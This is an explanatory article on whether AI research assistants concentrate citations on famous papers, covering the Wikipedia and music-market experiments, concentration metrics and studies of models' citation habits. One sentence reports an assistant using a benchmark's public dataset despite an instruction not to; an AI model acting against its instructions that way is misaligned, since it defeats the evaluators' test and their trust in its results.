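A Wikipedia article summarises a topic in prose and cites a few papers, so it is closer to an AI research assistant's written answer than an announcement that gives readers a list to choose from. To test Wikipedia's influence, Thompson and Hanley paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and held back the others. By February 2017, the pages with the new material had received more than two million views.

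Thompson and Hanley first looked for changes in the language of chemistry. For each Wikipedia article, they measured how closely the wording of journal articles resembled it before and after the upload date, then compared the change for uploaded and withheld articles. Uploading raised the average similarity by 0.033 percentage points from a base of 1.48%, a relative increase of about 2%. The effect was concentrated among journal articles on closely related topics. They roughly estimate that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 scientific papers to some extent.

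The effect was clearest in introductions, where authors describe earlier work, and weakest in abstracts and methods sections. So Wikipedia may change how chemists present their research more than how they do it. But the comparison ended nine months after the upload, and many of the experiments in the journal articles would have begun before then.

Uploading an article also put its references in front of readers, so the trial could test the effect on citations. Papers listed in the uploaded articles gained 91% more citations than papers listed in the withheld ones. This result is less secure than the one on wording, because it rests on 107 observations from only 43 Wikipedia articles and depends on the statistical method. Two models designed for counts gave the 91% figure, which was statistically significant, while an ordinary regression gave an increase of about 24% that could easily be due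 to chance. Thompson and Hanley also uploaded econometrics articles, but these had less than a thirtieth of the views, too few to show whether there was an effect.

The extra citations also don't prove that anyone read the papers. Thompson and Hanley acknowledge that some authors may have read only the Wikipedia article and copied its references. Authors almost never cite Wikipedia itself, so their reference lists don't show its influence. The influence of an AI research assistant would be just as hard to see if authors cited the papers it found without mentioning the tool.

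### What happens when people see what is popular

Search tools often display citation counts or use them in ranking. It is hard to know how a paper would have fared without these counts, because each paper has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by studying songs instead of papers and letting the same songs gain popularity separately in several groups of listeners.

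They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A random fifth of the participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. A song's popularity in this group served as a measure of its quality. The researchers divided the other participants among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

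In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person, so position gave popular songs no advantage. In the second, people who saw download counts also saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Ranking the songs by popularity increased the inequality further. The second version changed the layout as well as the order, so the experiment does not show exactly how much of the increase came from position.

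Popularity information also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this by the average difference in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. For example, shares of 5%, 3% and 1% in three worlds differ by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The differences were larger when people saw the download counts, and larger still when the songs were listed in order of those counts. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Someone who saw only one world could easily have mistaken its hits for the best songs.

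*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity figures so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

Popularity might influence which papers scientists cite less than it influences which free songs people download, because citing takes more effort and a paper's claims can turn out to be wrong, whereas a song is largely a matter of taste. But repeated exposure might strengthen the influence of popularity in science. Scientists see the same famous papers repeatedly in reference lists, talks and search results, while participants in the song experiment could use the website only once and could not discuss the songs.

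### From lists to written answers

Some AI research assistants return a ranked list, and their users probably favour the top results too. The size of the effect may differ from that in the NBER email announcements, whose readers were choosing among new papers on many subjects, often with no particular question in mind. A researcher who asks an assistant whether naps improve memory has a reason to skip a first result that does not answer the question.

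The announcements also favoured different papers each time, more or less by chance, whereas an assistant that adds a bonus for citations would favour highly cited papers in every search. This would resemble the second version of the music experiment, except that participants there could see the download counts and choose to ignore them. A user who does not know that citations affected the ranking cannot choose to ignore their effect.

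A written answer often leaves out papers that a ranking would only place lower. Every subscriber to the NBER email can see the tenth paper, though it is less prominent than the first. When an assistant writes an answer about naps, the reader may not see the candidate papers it did not cite. The experiments on lists cannot show how being left out affects a paper, because even the lowest entry in them was visible.

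The Wikipedia trial comes closer, because the withheld references did not appear on the site. But it compared papers in a new Wikipedia article with papers on topics that had no new article, so it did not measure whether the included papers gained citations that would otherwise have gone to others on the same topic. If an author has room for five references on naps and takes all five from an assistant's answer, the author will not cite any paper the assistant left out, even one the author would have preferred.

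## What counts as distortion and how it is measured

An AI research assistant distorts the literature only relative to a baseline, which is some other selection of papers. Researchers have compared assistants' selections with the references authors chose themselves, with experts' judgements of relevance, and with random choices among relevant papers. Another baseline is the set of papers that later prove useful.

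### Authors' own reference lists

Most tests of literature search treat a paper's published reference list as the correct answer. They report precision, the share of the tool's results that are on the list, and recall, the share of the list that the tool found:

precision = |R ∩ G| / |R|
recall = |R ∩ G| / |G|

R is the set of papers the tool returned, and G is the authors' list. A relevant paper that the authors did not know about lowers precision as much as an irrelevant one.

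In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) argue that human reference lists are not ground truth. They took 250 computer science papers from June 2025 and built a deep research agent that searched three catalogues, followed references up to three steps and reranked the results. A separate language model then scored each reference's relevance to the paper from 0 to 100, using the reference's title and abstract. The researchers compared each paper's own reference list with the same number of top results from the rerankers, because a longer list would include weaker papers.

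The grading model gave 51% of the authors' references a score of at least 60, compared with 86% and 88% for the two strongest rerankers. Much of this gap depends on the cutoff. Another 38% of the authors' references scored exactly 40, the score for treating the paper's subject as a secondary matter. With a cutoff of 40, about 90% would pass, compared with at least 98% for the rerankers.

The rerankers also had an advantage because they selected papers for topical similarity, which is close to what the grading model scored. Authors also cite work for other reasons. For example, PyTorch, a software library, scored 20 as a reference in a paper on AI safety, but authors who used it were right to cite it. Sahu and colleagues accept such reasons for citing, and acknowledge that they did not check the grades against human ratings.

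They also found that people cite direct collaborators 2.5 times as often as the strongest rerankers do (5.1% of references against about 2%). They formally define these citations as papers that share at least one author with the citing paper, so the figure measures self-citation. Other papers by past collaborators made up 7.0% of people's references and 5.0–5.4% of the rerankers', a smaller difference. Neither difference is large enough to explain the gap in relevance, and the self-cited papers scored slightly higher than people's other references.

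Reference lists are a good baseline for measuring whether a tool changes what researchers cite, but they are a poor test of whether it finds the right papers. Only 17% of the strongest reranker's top 20 results were on the authors' reference lists, though the grading model rated most of its results relevant.

### Experts, chance and later usefulness

Expert judgement can separate important papers from incidental ones, which a simple recall score counts equally. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used as a benchmark an earlier review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The review covered 102 articles containing the phrase, with 18 classified as substantial and 84 as passing mentions. A tool that found only the 18 would have a recall of 18%, yet would have found nearly everything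 a reader needs. A published benchmark can also be compromised if the tool being tested finds the answers online. One assistant used the review's public dataset despite an instruction not to, and the researchers discarded its search.

Experts may not agree on which papers to cite. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight experts to choose up to ten papers from panels of 30. The experts' pooled choices were statistically indistinguishable from random selection. But one person completed 41 of the 53 tasks, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

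Random choice is a baseline that requires no judgement of quality. If a tool cites ten of 100 relevant papers in each answer, each paper would have a 10% chance of being cited under random choice, so the tool clearly favours a paper that it cites in half of its answers. The comparison cannot show whether the preference is justified, because a good assistant should be more likely to cite a large trial than a flawed pilot study.

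Later usefulness is the measure closest to what readers care about, which is whether they missed a finding that other researchers later confirmed, extended or applied. But usefulness can take decades to appear. The 1958 method for making graphite oxide would have looked unimportant for most of the next half-century. Later citations are also a circular measure of usefulness if the assistant influenced which papers were cited. Replications or clinical use would be better evidence, though visibility affects those too.

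### When concentration helps

Concentration has benefits. When researchers cite the same definitions and test their methods on the same data, as network scientists do with Zachary's study of a small group, readers can compare their results. Concentration can also help readers spend their limited time on better studies. If most studies of naps have ten participants and no control group, an assistant that sends everyone to the few large trials will increase concentration and improve the reviews that readers write.

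This defence depends on the assistant favouring better papers and not just more familiar ones. Even if it usually does, its mistakes affect everyone who uses it. Suppose ten research groups each have a 30% chance of overlooking an important trial. If they search independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they all rely on one assistant with a 30% chance of leaving the trial out, that chance is 30%. Using different assistants helps only if they favour different papers, but Alemohammad and colleagues found that eleven models from three companies largely favoured the same ones.

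Researchers could test the quality argument by grading papers on their methods, without seeing author names or citation counts, and then comparing papers with equal grades. If an assistant still favours the more famous papers, the quality measured by the grades doesn't fully explain its preference.

### Measuring concentration

Three common measures describe how unevenly citations fall on papers. Let x_i be the citations that paper i receives, C the total number of citations and s_i = x_i / C the paper's share. The top-decile share is the fraction of citations that goes to the most cited tenth of papers:

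T = (Σ x_i) / C, summed over the most cited 10% of papers

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Evans used to study online journals, is the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σ s_i²

If five papers receive 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 of ten citations, H = 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. An even split gives 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally cited papers that would produce the same value, which is 2.5 for the uneven split and 5 for the even one. Some sources use percentages, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* does for market shares, and on that scale 0.40 becomes 4,000.

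The Gini coefficient averages the differences between all pairs of papers:

G = (Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|) / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of papers and x̄ is their mean citation count. The coefficient is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper among very many has all the citations. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) reports averages of about 0.58 for papers within a journal and 0.67 for papers from one institution.

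| How ten citations are spread | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 and five uncited papers | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The two measures agree in the second row by coincidence. Including uncited papers raises the Gini coefficient, so anyone who reports one for an assistant needs to specify whether it covers only the papers cited, all the candidates retrieved or the whole field.

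Both measures also depend on the number of papers. Pan and colleagues prefer the Gini coefficient because the Herfindahl-Hirschman index changes with the size of the literature. But *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient* (Deltas, 2003) showed that the coefficient comes out too low in small populations. If one of five papers has all ten citations, the coefficient is only 0.80. Comparing groups of equal size avoids much of this problem.

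### Measuring popularity, age and overlap

A raw citation count is hard to interpret because fields differ in how much they cite and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Citation percentile compares a paper with others from the same field and year:

percentile = 100 × (papers in the group with fewer citations) / (papers in the group)

Forty citations might put a mathematics paper from 2024 at the 98th percentile and a molecular biology paper from 2005 at the 50th.

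To detect recency bias, researchers can subtract the median reference age of a baseline list from that of the assistant's list. If the medians are four years for the assistant and seven for the baseline, the difference is −3 years, so the assistant cites newer work. Lists with the same median can still differ. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) found that the existing papers GPT-4o suggested had the same median publication year as the human authors' references, but included fewer of both the oldest and the newest works.

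The usual measure of overlap between two lists A and B, whether from different models or from repeated runs of one model, is the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of ten papers that share four contain 16 different papers, so their Jaccard index is 4/16 = 0.25. Whether that is high depends on the number of papers available. Two random selections of ten from the same 30 papers share 3.3 on average, which gives an index of about 0.2. Two random selections of ten from a literature of millions would almost never share a paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found values between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs of models that named papers from memory. Those values are far above chance, although they would be close to chance if the models had chosen ten papers from a set of 30.

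Overlap and concentration are directly related. If several reference lists contain K citations in total, then

H = 1/K + (2/K²) × (papers shared, added up over all pairs of lists)

For example, the lists {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D} contain six citations, and each of the three pairs of lists shares one paper. The formula gives 1/6 + 6/36 = 0.33, the same as squaring each paper's share of the citations and adding the results. For a fixed number of citations, concentration therefore depends only on how much the lists given to different users overlap, and it rises with that overlap.

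### Tests with real papers

In the simplest study design, researchers ask a model for references and compare them with a published list. Algaba and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of each of 10,000 papers, and requested as many references as the paper had. This comparison shows where the model departs from authors' habits, but not which list is better. The papers came from 1999 to 2021, so the model may have seen some of their reference lists in training, and a model that had memorised those lists would look unbiased.

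Masking citations makes the comparison more precise. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 conference papers on language processing. For each gap, they gave a model the surrounding sentences, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works cited. The model then wrote a replacement sentence and named the same number of papers. All the test papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But the test papers could also cite recent work that was missing from the training data, which makes the models' references look older.

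The design also lets researchers account for why authors cite a paper. Papers that authors criticised or contrasted with their own work averaged 322 citations, compared with 670 for papers they mentioned as background. A model that wrote more background and less criticism could therefore seem biased towards popular papers, even if it chose papers for each purpose as a human would.

Neither design can separate a paper's reputation from its content. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) separates them by swapping metadata, much as studies of hiring discrimination send out similar applications under different names. A model chose the best of ten papers for a question. The researchers then swapped authority cues, such as venue, citation count and author h-index, between prominent and obscure papers, keeping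 titles, abstracts and order the same. The flip rate is the share of choices that change after the swap.

Researchers do not need to know which paper is best, because each set of papers serves as its own control. Some changes in a model's choice may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. A consistent shift towards papers with more prestigious metadata is better evidence of bias, and Jinadu and colleagues also measured this. They do not count a model's use of authority cues as bias when the user asks for highly cited work.

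The same logic applies to access to papers. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran two AI agents with identical prompts before and after signing in to a university library, so changes in what each agent found came mainly from access.

Having a model choose its citations from a random panel of papers removes the influence of search. Alemohammad and colleagues collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way to train a small AI model to imitate a larger one. For each of 120 writing tasks, they drew a panel of 30 papers at random, invented the author names, reassigned the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. The model could cite at most ten. For the matched baseline, they randomly drew as many papers as the model had cited from the same panel, and repeated the draw 150 times.

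The limit of ten references was essential because, in trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, with no apparent preference among them. The design isolates the final choice of references, but all the papers covered one topic and had between 50 and 500 citations, so it cannot show how a model treats obscure or famous papers.

### Tests with real users

Unlike these designs, access logs from before and after an assistant's launch can show what researchers do with its suggestions, provided there is a comparison group. Suppose the most cited tenth of articles goes from 30% to 36% of views at a library after it introduces an assistant, and from 30% to 34% over the same period at a similar library without one. The assistant's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two percentage points, assuming the two libraries would otherwise have changed alike.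 Logs also omit researchers who cite a paper from the assistant's summary without opening it.

In a randomised trial, researchers would give an assistant to half of a group of authors and compare the two halves' references. To test one feature, they could give everyone the assistant but switch off its citation bonus for half of them. They would also need to measure concentration across all the reference lists in each half, not just within each one. Authors without the assistant might use a similar tool, which would hide part of the assistant's effect. A trial that ends when the authors submit their papers would also miss any later cumulative advantage.

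### Errors that look like bias

Citation counts grow with age, so a tool that favours older papers will seem to favour popular ones. Counts also change after authors choose what to cite. Someone who cited a paper when it had 11 citations did not choose a famous paper, even if it has 400 today. *Loss of sustainability in scientific work* (2022) notes that average citations drop steeply for the last decade of papers in its physics data because those papers have had less time to be cited. Ranking papers by percentile within their publication year helps, but it is of little use for papers from the past few months, most of which have hardly any citations. Algaba and colleagues also compared citation counts five and ten years after publication.

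Small samples look concentrated by chance. If ten citations fall independently and at random on five papers, the expected Herfindahl-Hirschman index is

1/n + (1 − 1/n)/K = 0.20 + 0.80/10 = 0.28

The 0.40 in the earlier example is therefore 0.12 above chance, not 0.20. In random draws by Alemohammad and colleagues, the most-cited tenth of papers received 15.6% of citations across 120 tasks and about 18.7% across a subset of 53, even though no paper had an advantage. Comparing either figure with an even 10% would make a tool that picks papers at random look biased.

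Invented references can also bias measures of how recent a model's citations are, mainly when the model cites from memory. Naser asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and could not confirm 74% of the recent ones and 55% of the seminal ones. If a model named 100 of each, removing unconfirmed references at these rates would leave 26 recent and 45 seminal ones, reducing the recent share from 50% to 37%. Keeping them can cause the opposite error. Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed to prefer recent work only because its invented references had recent dates.

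The result also depends on how strictly researchers match references to real papers. When Naser accepted looser matches, the proportion of one model's (GPT-4o-mini's) references that remained unconfirmed fell from 45% to 17%.

References confirmed as real may also be unusually famous, because models reproduce references to famous papers more reliably. Algaba and colleagues allowed for this by comparing them with an equal number of the most cited references from each author's list. If 11 of 25 generated references were real, for example, they compared those 11 with the 11 most cited references in the author's list. In Liu and colleagues' study, the share of references that could be confirmed ranged from 40% to 82% between models, compared with 87% for the human references, so they repeated their analysis using only the places in the text where every model had named a real paper. This makes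 the models easier to compare, but probably leaves out the obscure topics on which they are most likely to fail.

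## What models cite from memory

When a chatbot answers a question without searching, the real papers it names are ones it learned about in training, and most of them are famous. Testing models without search removes the effects of the search index and ranking, leaving only those of the training text and the request.

### Why famous papers are easier to remember

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text and adjusting after each error. The more often a passage appears in the training text, the better the model can reproduce it. A paper with 1,000 citations has its title in 1,000 reference lists, and probably in lecture notes, blog posts and online discussions too, while a paper with ten citations appears in ten lists, some of which may be missing from the training text. A model can therefore favour highly cited papers without being given citation counts.

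Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how recall improves with citations. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 answers by hand. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 were real papers with mistakes in details such as the authors, journal or year, and 17 did not exist. Niimi then scored how closely each real paper's generated record matched the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The fitted line was

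similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

This gives about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000. The model got titles and first authors right more often as citations rose, but rarely got co-authors and journals right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Its accuracy on publication years did not improve with citations. Niimi suggests that the model usually guesses a year when the topic was popular.

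Niimi also proposes two thresholds: recall starts to replace guesswork at about 90 citations, and the model reproduces records almost word for word above 1,248. The second threshold is doubtful because 1,248 is the citation count of the least cited paper in the near-perfect group, and GPT-4.1 still made mistakes on papers with far more citations. For example, it gave a paper with 19,612 citations the wrong year and a title that seems to blend it with survey articles on the same subject. Because the study used only 100 records from one field, the upward trend is better supported than either threshold.

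Models have more trouble recalling recent papers because those papers have had less time to appear in other texts. If two papers each gain 50 citations a year, but one came out ten years before the training data ends and the other six months before, the first will be in 500 reference lists by then and the second in 25.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for papers in 40 areas of computer science. The share of references the researchers could not trace to a real paper rose with the stated publication year, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so most were probably trained on little or nothing from 2025. When the researchers repeated a request, the papers that recurred most often were well known, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used method for analysing images.

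### GPT-4o's references for 10,000 papers

A model may recall famous papers accurately without preferring them to the papers an author would choose. Algaba and colleagues tested for this preference by comparing GPT-4o's suggestions with authors' own references, in a study released in 2025 and published in *Quantitative Science Studies* in 2026. The 10,000 papers they studied came from highly ranked journals across the sciences, social sciences and humanities, and contained 274,951 references. GPT-4o suggested almost as many, of which 116,939 (43%) matched a record in a large database of publications. The share that exist is probably a little higher, because a manual check of 100 references found that all 42 the matching procedure had classed as real existed, and so did five of the other 58.

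About 90% of GPT-4o's references that existed were among the most cited 10% of papers from their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. Authors also favour highly cited work, but their own references were in the top 1% less than half as often. The percentiles compare papers of the same field and age, so the gap cannot come from GPT-4o choosing older papers or more heavily cited fields.

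Because the model recalls famous papers better, the researchers also compared only the most cited references from each author's list. The gap remained in most fields but was not statistically significant in history, philosophy, geography, geology or medicine.

GPT-4o also favoured prestigious journals. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were among the ten most common journals in its real references but not in the authors' references, while only the authors' top ten included *PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters*. It also tended to name papers with short titles and few authors. Algaba and colleagues had expected this, because longer strings of text are harder to learn and reproduce accurately. A paper's chance of being named may therefore depend partly on the length of its title, which has little to do with its merit.

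The suggestions were mostly on the right subject, with titles about as similar in meaning to the citing paper as those of its actual references. Only 9% of the suggestions that were real papers appeared on that paper's own reference list, so GPT-4o was not just reproducing memorised lists. About 29% also appeared among its suggestions for other papers in the sample. Authors in the same field also share many references, so that figure would have to be compared with a human baseline before it could count as evidence of narrowing.

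GPT-4o's apparent preference for recent work came only from its invented references. If Niimi is right that models guess publication years, the dates on those references are weak evidence of which real papers a model tends to cite.

The version of GPT-4o in this study dates from August 2024, and newer models have long since replaced it. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, by Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, had already reported a preference for highly cited work in GPT-4. It used papers published at four AI conferences after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised their reference lists.

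### Newer models

Naser audited ten models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The median citation count of their confirmed references ranged from 359 to 1,132 across models, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed references were free to read (open access), compared with roughly 50–55% of the literature. Naser attributes this to models training largely on text that is free online. If so, open access affects what models cite from memory as well as what search tools can read. Another possibility is that famous papers are more likely to have a free copy somewhere.

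These figures overstate the bias. Naser's prompts asked for the "most important and influential papers" or the "most significant recent advances" on a topic, and such requests should return highly cited papers. Algaba and colleagues asked only for relevant references. The audit's totals also seem to include prompts in which the model chose from a list of papers, because 42% of all references were unconfirmed, a lower rate than for either recent or seminal papers when the models worked from memory. If so, the medians partly describe papers that the models were given.

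Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, gave the same 10,000 papers to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o had failed to name any verifiable reference for 779 of the papers, and Claude failed for only 89. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the models' reference lists from the papers' own. A classifier that used only the pattern of citations among the listed papers identified GPT-4o's lists with 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers that used the meaning of the titles reached 83% to 93% for GPT-4o, and one reached 77% for Claude. The papers in a remembered list therefore cite one another much as those in a paper's own list do, but their content differs in ways that a classifier can detect. The study does not establish what those differences are, though short titles may be one of them.

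### Replacing authors' citations

The best evidence on newer models comes from Liu and colleagues, who removed 132,913 citations from language-processing papers and asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to replace them.

The models' bias toward famous papers was strongest when they cited a paper to support a claim. For these citations, the papers DeepSeek-V3.2 chose had about 4.5 times as many citations as those the authors chose, and GPT-5.1's had about 3.6 times as many. The gap was much smaller when a sentence criticised a paper or contrasted it with the authors' own work. In those cases, two of the weaker models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B, chose papers with slightly fewer citations than the authors' choices.

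The models cited older work than human authors did, and the difference was largest for critical or contrasting citations, at 1.6 to 3.3 years. Authors usually contrast their work with recent competing work, which was 2.25 years old on average. An assistant that compares a new method with a famous older one but leaves out the latest competitor can make the new method look better than it is.

The training cutoff may explain why this finding differs from the results for GPT-4o, whose real references were no older than the authors'. GPT-4o's training data extended past all the papers in its test, whereas the authors in Liu and colleagues' study could cite work too new for the models to have seen. The cutoff does not explain everything, though, because when the researchers counted only works from before 2024, the age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years wider for critical or contrasting citations than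 for others.

The models criticised or contrasted a paper in 10.7% to 17.2% of their citations, compared with 19% for the authors. Where the authors had done so, the models did the same only 35% to 51% of the time. One conference paper cited evidence that language models fail to apply an understanding of other people's minds when they make decisions. In its place, GPT-5.1 cited a different paper for the claim that this ability can emerge in language models, which would give readers the opposite impression of the research.

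Another language model sorted the sentences into supporting, critical and neutral, and it might have labelled the models' wording as more favourable than it was. To check this, three people labelled a sample of 90 citations. By majority vote, they labelled 18% of GPT-5.1's versions as critical or contrasting, compared with 26% of the originals, so errors in the automatic labels don't fully explain the softening.

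A better objection is that the models saw only the sentences on either side of the gap, so they had to guess the authors' argument, including any reasons for disagreeing with anyone. GPT-5.1 was just as uncritical when it could read the whole paragraph and the abstract, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. The result applies most directly to tools that draft a literature review on their own, because a researcher who asks for papers that contradict a particular claim has already supplied the criticism.

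Models citing from memory also choose more widely than authors in one respect. Authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited the author or a direct collaborator in 0.5% to 1.6%. Liu and colleagues also counted the steps between citing and cited authors in a network of people who have written papers together. The average was 3.4 steps for the authors' choices and 3.65 to 3.89 for the models', although the team could trace a path for only about a quarter of the authors' citations. A model could introduce researchers to work from outside their circle, but some of what it leaves out may come from colleagues who know the subject best. A wider choice for each author also doesn't guarantee a wider one for the field, because authors in many different circles could all receive the same famous papers.

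### Why removing invented references is not enough

Models still invent references, and how often they do so depends heavily on the request. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the share of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95% across models and was 51% for GPT-5. In Naser's audit, the range was 11% to 57%, and the smaller GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, whereas Xu and colleagues required 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, which makes it harder for a model to list only papers it can recall.

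Invented references are much rarer in finished papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four collections of papers and measured how far the share they could not trace had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.2% and 1.9% of references, depending on the collection. They estimate about 147,000 invented references for 2025 across the four collections.

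A tool can catch most invented references by looking each one up in a database, but this doesn't show whether a real paper was a good choice. The figures for GPT-4o's preference for the top 1% cover only references that passed this kind of check.

Some ways of avoiding invented citations could increase popularity bias. Naser found that a title cited by only one model was real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a title cited by three or more, and recommends using agreement between models as a filter. The filter would also discard real papers that only one model cites, and these are probably the less famous ones.

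A model that avoids naming papers it is unsure of could have the same effect. Naser's audit included an older and a newer model from each of two families:

| Model | Unconfirmed references | Median citations of confirmed references | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 743 | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11% | 1,036 | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 49% | 743 | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 362 | 77% |

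GPT-5-mini invented far fewer references than its predecessor, and the real papers it cited were more famous. It also gave fewer than half as many references, perhaps because it left out papers it remembered only faintly. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more references than its own predecessor and cited less famous papers. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and the other models in the audit show no clear trend, but the table gives no reason to expect popularity bias to disappear as invention declines.

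Zhao and colleagues examined the real references in papers that also contained untraceable references, assuming that AI had probably suggested some of the real ones too. These tended to be by more productive and more cited authors than the references in similar papers without untraceable entries. Zhao's team calls this evidence suggestive. But people who cited invented references also tended to have published less before, and newcomers may rely on well-known names even without AI.

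### When the model can search

All of these tests are open to the objection that many assistants now search before they cite. A tool that retrieves papers from an index can find one that has no citations, or one that appeared last week, whether or not its model could cite it from memory. Algaba and colleagues accept that their experiment does not reproduce ordinary use, and they expected search-based tools to have effects more like those of earlier academic search engines.

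The objection limits what memory tests can predict about a specialised assistant such as Asta or Consensus. It applies less to general chatbots, which may answer from memory without making this clear to the user. Memory also still influences a model that searches, because the model writes the queries. A model that remembers one famous study of napping may search for that study's terms, or even its title, and miss work that uses other words. The model also chooses among the results, and could again favour familiar papers.

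There is little direct evidence on how much search helps. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search for 599 of the gaps. In this sample, a third of the authors' citations were critical or contrasting, compared with 10.9% of the model's without search and 10.2% with it, so search left the model's softer tone essentially unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that the differences between models and authors arise when the model writes, not from a lack of access to papers. That is reasonable for tone, but the test did not measure the papers' age or citation counts, which search seems most likely to change.

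Xu and colleagues found that online search had no consistent effect on how often models invented references, which is surprising because a search should reveal whether a paper exists. But they turned on search together with an instruction to reason step by step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search. The models may also have searched and still relied on memory. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fan and colleagues, which found that AI agents depend on what they learned in training even when they can look things up.

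Researchers could settle much of this with Liu and colleagues' design by having the same model fill the same gaps with and without search, then comparing the age and citation percentile of the papers it chose. A preference for famous papers that persisted with search would have to come from the model, the index or the ranking. Repeating the test with the citation bonus switched off would help to separate these causes.

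## Which papers the tools can find

An AI research assistant that searches can cite a paper its model never learned about in training. However good the paper is, the assistant can find it only if the search index has a record of it and the query matches something in that record.

### Matching a question to a paper

Keyword search matches words, while search by meaning compares embeddings. BM25, a common scoring method for keyword search, scores a record higher the more often it contains the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. According to Tay in *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, a drawback of embeddings is that users see only a similarity score, whereas with keyword search they can see which words led to a paper. Some tools use both methods. Scopus AI, for example, has a language model write a keyword query, runs a search by meaning alongside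 it, and merges the results.

Both methods can match only the text that the index stores. Al Kalbani and colleagues searched two databases for "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which covers full texts, returned 183. Embeddings have the same limit. If the index stores only abstracts, and a paper on sleeping pills reports a useful result about naps only on its ninth page, the abstract's embedding will not reflect that result.

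Following citations can find papers that both kinds of search miss. From one relevant paper, a tool can move back to the works in its reference list or forward to later papers that cite it, whatever words they use. Ai2, the institute that makes Asta, says the tool's paper-finding function follows citations. If nobody has cited a paper, a tool can reach it through citations only by moving forward from one of the works in that paper's reference list.

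### Inside Asta

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa explain that Asta's report function turns each question into two queries, a keyword search of about 108 million abstracts and a search of more than 12 million open-access full texts, divided into snippets of around 500 words. Asta takes up to 256 snippets and 20 abstracts, scores them by a mix of BM25 and embedding similarity, and uses a reranker to select the best 50 passages. For the audit's ten questions about research metrics, the reports cited 262 papers in the first round and 273 in the second, or about 26 and 27 per report. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa give a first-round average of 22, which does not match their own counts.

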